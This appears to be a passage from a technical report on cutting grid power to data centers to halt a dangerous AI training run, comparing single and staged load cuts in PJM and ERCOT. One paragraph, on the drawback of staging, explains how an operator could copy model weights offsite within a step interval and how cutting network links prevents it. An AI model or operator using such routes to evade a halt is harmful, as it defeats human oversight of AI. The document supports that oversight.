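This makes sense during a shortage. PJM asks for only as many megawatts of reduction as it expects to need, so there should be little or no surplus. Too slow a response is the greater danger because ordinary customers could lose power in the meantime.

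Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires data centers and other large loads of at least 75 MW that connect after the end of 2025 to have, where necessary, equipment that lets utilities cut their supply remotely. Utilities can use it when ERCOT orders customers off the grid during a shortage.

### When the grid has power to spare

An order to halt a training run could come when none of the conditions for these emergency procedures apply. If 1,000 MW of data centers had switched to backup power on the evening of July 2, power plants could have kept running at the same output, and PJM would have had 1,000 MW more for its remaining customers. At 3 a.m. in April, the same switch might leave a 1,000 MW surplus and could push voltage too high.

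In a shortage, PJM can start with the zones where cutting load helps most, but an authority trying to stop a particular training run has to cut power wherever that run is taking place, even if the nearby lines are already carrying as much surplus power as they can.

PJM has separate procedures for times of low demand. The revision history in Manual 13 lists a 2009 procedure for high voltage and low load and a 2015 advisory for periods when generation may approach its minimum. It also mentions a measure to control excess generation in a local area. These steps deal with the surplus that a nighttime cut would worsen, but PJM wrote them to manage generation and voltage, and the backup-generator procedure does not refer to them.

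To cut data-center load on such a night, PJM could still use the contacts and the ALL-CALL from its backup-generator procedure. It would have to tell each site when or how fast to leave the grid, and lower generation to match. If the training run were the only emergency, PJM would also need a different legal basis, because the Energy Department's orders for PJM rested on high demand and shortages of electricity and equipment.

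## Deciding between one cut and a staged cut

PJM's backup-generator procedure would let every site in a zone disconnect from the grid in the same second. An authority that used the procedure for a halt would still have to decide whether to remove the load all at once or in steps.

The table applies the earlier frequency estimates to single cuts of three sizes. The reported ceiling in Texas is 60.4 Hz, which also serves here as a benchmark for the East.

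| Load removed at once | Peak in the Eastern Interconnection | Peak in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 1,000 MW | 60.02–60.04 Hz | 60.13–60.15 Hz |
| A regional cluster, 4,000 MW | 60.09–60.15 Hz | 60.50–60.62 Hz |
| All data centers | 60.38–60.62 Hz or higher (16,600 MW or more) | 60.48–60.88 Hz (3,800–5,700 MW) |

### One site of about 1 GW

In the East, a cut of this size doesn't need to be staged to protect frequency, since PJM lost almost four times as much in July 2026. Voltage at the site's own connection matters more. Dropping 1,000 MW would raise that voltage by about 2% at the short-circuit strength used earlier for Northern Virginia, and by about 6% at a connection with less than half that strength (5,000 MVA).

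One cut is therefore defensible at a well-connected eastern campus, once the utility has checked the voltage and any large power plant nearby. If the campus is weakly connected or shares its lines with such a plant, the authority should cut the load in steps or have the grid operator lower the plant's output first.

In Texas, a 1,000 MW cut would use about a third of ERCOT's 3,200 MW limit, leaving 2,200 MW for any neighboring sites that dropped out in response. Neighboring sites might well drop out, because Cheng found that none of the sites in his four groups meets ERCOT's new ride-through requirements. Huang notes that the requirements are not retroactive and exempt most existing sites.

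However, each group was drawing less than 3,200 MW in June 2026. If the campus belonged to one of them, the whole group could have dropped out without exceeding the limit. One cut is defensible in Texas too, but ERCOT would have to check again as the groups grow.

Texas has a 1,000 MW cap on the load that a single failure may directly disconnect at newer projects. The cap may not suit a deliberate cut because it is meant for faults, which cause voltage dips that a planned cut does not. The number could also change. ERCOT's *ROS Report* (2025) records that participants in a committee review questioned whether 1 GW was the right value. ERCOT replied that the figure came from an existing study, that more studies were under way, and that it was willing to revisit it.

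Larger campuses will need a separate decision. *ERCOT Large Load Modeling Requirements and Model Quality Test* (Kang, 2026) notes that some individual loads seeking a connection in Texas exceed 1 GW. Cutting a 2,000 MW campus all at once would leave only 1,200 MW of the limit for its neighbors, which is a good reason to cut it in two steps.

### A regional cluster of about 4 GW

In Northern Virginia, for example, the Loudoun County cluster has a maximum load of about 4,248 MW and the Prince William cluster about 2,186 MW, according to a presentation by Dominion's engineers and Wharton. The two do not necessarily peak at the same time. A 4 GW cut would remove nearly all of the Loudoun load, or about 60% of the load of both clusters together.

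If neighboring sites followed in the same proportion as in the second wave of July 2026, the grid would lose about 5,500 MW of load. If every other data center in the two clusters followed, it would lose up to about 6,400 MW. Even that loss would raise Eastern frequency to no more than about 60.24 Hz.

Voltage is a more serious concern. The earlier formula, which treats all the load as being at one substation, gives a rise from 1.04 pu to about 1.17 pu. That is surely too high, because the load is spread over dozens of substations and nearby generators would absorb some of the surplus reactive power. PJM's chart of six 230 kV substations in the wider region during the July 2026 event goes up to only 244 kV, or 1.06 pu. But voltage may have been higher inside the clusters, where high voltage apparently caused more sites to disconnect.

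On a busy summer day, a single 4 GW cut in Northern Virginia would probably not cause a wider blackout. It is defensible if the halt is urgent, but a staged cut is better whenever there is half an hour to spare. On a mild spring night, a single cut of this size would not be defensible unless the grid operator had simulated it under that night's conditions.

In Texas, cutting 4,000 MW at once would exceed the limit by 800 MW even before any neighboring site reacted, so a single cut is not defensible. ERCOT might be able to make it safe by charging batteries at the same moment, but it would need to have tested the arrangement beforehand.

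### All data centers in an interconnection

Nobody has published a complete count for the Eastern Interconnection. The 33,282 MW in NERC's survey includes sites in Texas and the West. If only half of it were in the East, an order covering every Eastern site would remove about 16,600 MW, enough to raise frequency to about 60.4 Hz or higher. The Eastern share is probably larger, and companies have built more data centers since the survey.

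Slides in NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) list 5,728 MW of large loads operating in Texas in February and another 3,058 MW with permission to start. These figures include cryptocurrency mines but exclude sites that did not go through ERCOT's process for connecting large loads.

Actual demand is usually lower than approved capacity. A question in ERCOT's FAQ cited 3,055 MW of modeled load and observed peaks of 2,026 MW. At the same ratio, actual demand from the 5,728 MW would be about 3,800 MW, still well above the limit.

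An authority would therefore have to stage a cut of this size in either interconnection. It would also need someone to coordinate the steps across balancing authorities, because each one's area control error (ACE) would mainly reflect the surplus in its own area. If eight balancing authorities each removed 1,000 MW of load in the same minute, frequency would respond to the combined loss of 8,000 MW.

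A coordinator could limit each step to 3,000 MW across the whole Eastern Interconnection, divided among several regions. At ten-minute intervals, removing 16,600 MW would take six steps, with the last one 50 minutes after the first. Removing the full 33,282 MW would take twelve steps over 110 minutes. The real schedule would probably be longer, because operators would have to shut down power plants along the way to offset such a large drop in demand.

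### The case for a single cut

One argument against staging is that PJM lost about 3,800 MW without warning in July 2026, reported no outages among other customers, and brought its area control error back within limits in nine minutes. A planned cut of that size should be easier to handle, since operators would have notice and there would be no fault.

This is good evidence for cuts of up to about 4 GW in the East, if they are spread over many substations and generators have plenty of footroom. It is not evidence about Texas, a single large campus, a night with low demand or a cut that lasts for days. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM was considering ride-through standards for data centers three weeks later, so PJM did not take the outcome as a sign that such losses are harmless.

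Opponents can also argue that delay might defeat the purpose of an urgent halt. How much this matters depends on the site. If the operator cooperates, filler work lets the load fall in steps without delaying the halt. Opening the breakers quickly gains little at a site with full backup power. Speed matters most at sites that have no backup power or where staff can shut off the backup supply at the same time.

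The authority can also choose the order in which it disconnects campuses. If the dangerous run is at one campus, the authority can disconnect that campus first, so the delay affects only the others. If the run spans several campuses, disconnecting one may stall the run at the rest. This would stop the run sooner, but the grid could lose most of the computing load at every campus in the first step.

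The more serious drawback of staging is that it warns an uncooperative operator whose site comes later. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. The operator could copy it elsewhere over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in under three minutes, well within a ten-minute interval. The authority could prevent this by cutting the sites' network links at the start. Servers that answer outside users would then go idle, so the grid operator would have to count the drop in their load as part of the first step.

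### The case for steps

In a dense cluster, the best reason to stage a cut is that steps give operators time to lower the voltage before more load disconnects. Before a single cut, operators could lower it only partway by switching off capacitors, because low voltage can also cause sites to disconnect. Davies (2026), in *NERC Releases Incident Reports Highlighting Lessons Learned*, describes cryptocurrency sites where cooling equipment tripped when voltage fell as little as 4% below normal. With steps, operators can switch off a few capacitors at a time and never need to push voltage far in either direction.

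Each step also shows how neighboring sites react. However, a site may do nothing at 1.06 pu and drop its entire load at 1.08 pu, so three uneventful steps do not prove that the fourth is safe if voltage has risen in the meantime. The evidence is much better if operators return voltage to its starting level before every step, because each step then tests the sites under nearly the same conditions.

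In Texas, the lower limit is enough reason to stage any cut that could remove more than 3,200 MW, counting load lost at neighboring sites. For a smaller cut, it is only a reason to check what else might disconnect. ERCOT based its original limit on the worst hour it found, so a larger single cut might be safe at other times, but an authority would need ERCOT's confirmation before relying on that.

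The frequency effects of simultaneous cuts in distant regions add up, while their voltage effects remain mostly separate. This is a weak reason to stage a cut to a single cluster in the East, but a decisive one when an order covers a whole interconnection.

A staged cut needs as much total footroom as a single cut, because generators have to produce 4,000 MW less whether the load drops all at once or in four steps of 1,000 MW. The intervals between steps give operators time to shut down some plants and raise others above their minimum output, so that enough of them can respond to the next step.

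### A schedule for 4 GW

The following schedule for Northern Virginia is an illustration. PJM, Dominion and NERC have not approved it, and a real schedule would depend on simulations of the day in question.

| Minutes after the first cut | Steps of 1,000 MW (total removed) | Steps of 500 MW (total removed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loudoun (1,000 MW) | Loudoun (500 MW) |
| 10 | Prince William (2,000 MW) | Prince William (1,000 MW) |
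| 20 | Loudoun (3,000 MW) | Loudoun (1,500 MW) |
| 30 | Loudoun (4,000 MW) | Prince William (2,000 MW) |
| 40 | | Loudoun (2,500 MW) |
| 50 | | Prince William (3,000 MW) |
| 60 | | Loudoun (3,500 MW) |
| 70 | | Loudoun (4,000 MW) |

Alternating between the clusters gives the voltage in each cluster more time to settle while load drops in the other. Both schedules end with two steps in Loudoun because the Prince William cluster is about half as large. Those two steps should use different substations.

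The ten-minute interval is based on the July 2026 event, when PJM took nine minutes to bring its ACE back within limits and Dominion connected its second reactor less than four minutes after the fault. A 1,000 MW step is only about a quarter of the July loss, so ten minutes should be enough to correct ACE and connect reactors on a similar day. In Texas, where frequency took more than 12 minutes to recover after the Odessa event, 15 minutes would be safer. The last of four steps would then come 45 minutes after the first.

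The size of the steps depends mainly on voltage. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) reports that Dominion requires large customers to keep sudden voltage changes at their connection to 3% or less. The rule is about power quality rather than emergencies, but it is a useful benchmark. By the earlier estimate, a 1,000 MW step would raise voltage by about 2%, and a 1,500 MW step by about 3.5%. A 500 MW step would raise it by only about 1%, which may be worth the additional 40 minutes at night or when operators know little about the neighboring sites.

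The two step sizes can also be combined. Two steps of 500 MW followed by three of 1,000 MW would end after 40 minutes, and the small early steps would reveal any unexpected reactions before the larger cuts began.

Operators can also spread out the cut within each step. In July 2024 the lost load was spread over about 60 points that averaged 25 MW each. A 1,000 MW step would involve about 40 points of that size. Opening one every ten seconds would spread the step over six and a half minutes, at about 150 MW per minute. The ten-minute wait should begin after the last one opens, so the whole schedule would take longer. A single AI campus has fewer connections, so it offers fewer such choices.

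#### The order of work

1. The authority tells PJM and Dominion which sites have to leave the grid and in what order. Dominion reads their current load from its meters and calls the neighboring data centers. PJM warns the grid operators around it, since much of each surplus will first flow to them.
2. PJM creates footroom. For a 1,000 MW step, it should have about 1,400 MW available within minutes, in case neighboring sites disconnect as they did in July 2026. Over the whole schedule it may need 5,500 MW.
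3. PJM lowers the output of any power plant that could overload a line or fall out of step when its neighbor's load disappears.
4. Dominion switches off about 100 MVAR of capacitors, roughly half of the surplus that the first step will leave. It prepares to switch off the rest when the load leaves.
5. Dominion turns off automatic reclosing on nearby lines until the cut is complete. An unrelated fault would then cause one voltage dip instead of several, although the line would stay out of service until operators restored it.
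6. The first group of sites leaves the grid in Loudoun, and Dominion switches off the remaining capacitors.
7. Operators compare the actual loss with the planned one. They wait until ACE is within its limit, voltage is back near its starting level and PJM has enough footroom for the next step.
8. They repeat the preparations for Prince William and take the second step there.

Some of the information for the first two items may already exist. In its Level 3 alert, NERC asked planners to tell balancing authorities how much data-center load each dangerous failure could remove. PJM could use those figures to estimate how much footroom it needs.

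PJM and Dominion could follow this list quickly only if they had rehearsed it beforehand, as India's operators did in 2020.

#### When to stop

Operators should hold the schedule if any of the following happens:

- Sites that are not on the list drop load, or the loss is clearly larger than planned.
- Voltage stays above its normal range, or any substation approaches 1.10 pu.
- ACE is still outside its limit after ten minutes, or frequency is not returning to 60 Hz.
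- Footroom is too small for the next step and the neighboring load that might follow.
- Generators and reactors have little capacity left to absorb reactive power.
- A generator or line trips, even if the cause seems unrelated.
- Disconnected load returns without permission.
- The control room loses contact with a site or a neighboring grid operator.

Holding means leaving the disconnected sites off while operators correct the problem. Reconnecting them in a hurry would cause a second disturbance. If generators have tripped and frequency is falling, the grid may be short of power, and reconnecting load would make the shortage worse.

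The authority should decide in advance what to do if a hold lasts a long time. It might accept a partial cut, or have the remaining sites stop their training runs but stay connected.

### If there is no time to stage

An authority that cannot wait 30 minutes should first make the cut smaller. A training run on one campus does not justify disconnecting a 4 GW cluster, and a single cut of 1 GW is defensible in most places. If the authority does not know which campus is running the job, it could start with sites without backup power, where cutting grid power also stops the computing.

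If the load is still too large to cut all at once, the first step can be as large as the grid can safely take, and the rest can follow later. In Texas, the earlier estimate was an ordered cut of about 2,300 MW, which leaves a margin in case neighboring sites also disconnect. In Northern Virginia, a first step of about 2,000 MW divided between the two clusters would be smaller than the first wave of disconnections in July 2026, after which high voltage apparently disconnected more sites. The other half of the load, also 2,000 MW, could follow ten minutes later.

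Even a few minutes of warning helps. While someone confirms the order, PJM can start lowering generation and tell battery operators to prepare to charge. Dominion can switch off the first capacitors and alert neighboring sites. The control room should always get a call before the breakers open, even if it has only 60 seconds to act.

Cutting 4,000 MW or more at once in Texas, or every site at once in the East, would carry a real risk of a blackout. To order such a cut, the authority would have to judge that the training run was more dangerous than an outage affecting hospitals, water systems and millions of homes. It should also consider that data centers with their own generators might keep computing after most other customers had lost power.

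### Bringing the load back

A halt can last for days, and operators adjust by lowering generation schedules, shutting down some plants and switching off capacitors. If 4,000 MW of data centers then returned in one step, supply would fall short of demand by as much as if four large generating units had failed together.

In its review of the July 2024 event, NERC called ramp rates for returning load "just as critical to system operations as generation ramping." Load that returns too quickly leaves the grid short of power, just as a power plant that starts too quickly leaves it with a surplus. Returning load also lowers the voltage, especially if the capacitors are still off. If voltage falls far enough, the sites' UPS systems may take over and remove the load again.

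The return of load in 2024 caused no significant problems. NERC still advised transmission operators to include ramp rates for connecting and reconnecting in their agreements with large customers.

#### What NERC found at cryptocurrency sites

In January 2026 NERC published a review of cryptocurrency mines that had dropped load after faults. According to Texas RE's *Considering Voltage-Sensitive Crypto Load Reductions*, the review covers cases in Texas where grid operators had expected the mines to stay fully connected.

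According to Davies, who summarizes the findings for an engineering consultancy, a mine restarts in stages. The power supplies stabilize, the computers boot and load the mining software, the software detects the mining hardware, and the cooling system returns to normal. Restarting can take a few minutes or much longer, depending on the equipment and whether staff have to reset it by hand.

Davies describes the resulting increase in load as gradual and predictable, whereas conventional data centers can return to full load almost immediately. The increase may be gradual, but its duration seems hard to predict, since the review recommends tracking how much restoration times vary. A grid operator could not assume a mine would be back within, say, 20 minutes.

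AI sites could behave either way. After a transfer to backup power, the servers keep running, so a UPS can return the full load to the grid within seconds or minutes. If staff have shut down the servers, they have to boot again, and the load rises in stages as it does at a mine. The largest increase may come later, when the training job restarts and tens of thousands of GPUs begin computing at once. The site should therefore warn the control room both before reconnecting and before restarting the job. Davies notes that some cryptocurrency sites are moving to AI work, so a site's past behavior may be a poor guide to its future behavior.

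#### Preventing an automatic return

The surest way to keep load off the grid is to leave the utility's breakers open and lock them so that nobody can close them remotely. If the breakers have to stay closed, for example to supply lighting or fire protection, site staff should set the UPS and transfer switches so that load returns to the grid only when someone switches it back by hand. Rotary UPS systems usually work this way already.

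In Texas, this would mean overriding a feature that ERCOT normally wants. ERCOT's new ride-through rule requires a site that stays connected through a voltage dip to return quickly to nearly its previous demand. That helps the grid after a brief fault, when generation is still at its earlier level. After a long halt, the same automatic controls could bring back hundreds of megawatts before any power plant was ready. Henry notes that the rule also covers how large loads return to normal operation, which operators must manage to keep demand from rising too fast.

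Utilities differ in how closely they control reconnection. Zahedi and colleagues compared their published requirements and found these rules:

| Utility or grid operator | Rule for returning load |
|---|---|
| PG&E, in California | The site needs the control center's permission after any separation |
| American Electric Power | The customer submits a plan with voltage thresholds, delays, block sizes and ramps |
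| Dominion | The customer submits a staged plan, with no set rate |
| Southern Company | The site follows approved procedures and tested ramp limits |
| ERCOT (2025 proposal) | Disconnected large loads return at staggered times |

PG&E's rule is the most useful model for ending a halt, because no site can reconnect until the control center agrees. When the authority lifts the order, sites should become eligible to reconnect, but the grid operator should decide when each one does.

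Ramp limits at individual sites are not enough because several sites may return at once. At Southern Company's normal limit of 20 MW per minute, a 500 MW site would take 25 minutes to return. If eight such sites started together, their combined 4,000 MW would return at 160 MW per minute. A grid operator that could raise generation by only 80 MW per minute would have to let four sites return first and the other four afterward, which would take 50 minutes.

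Before each group returns, operators would raise generation and reconnect some of the capacitors. They would then wait for frequency and voltage to settle, as they did during the cut. If most of the plants they shut down need several hours to restart, the first sites might have to wait until the next day.
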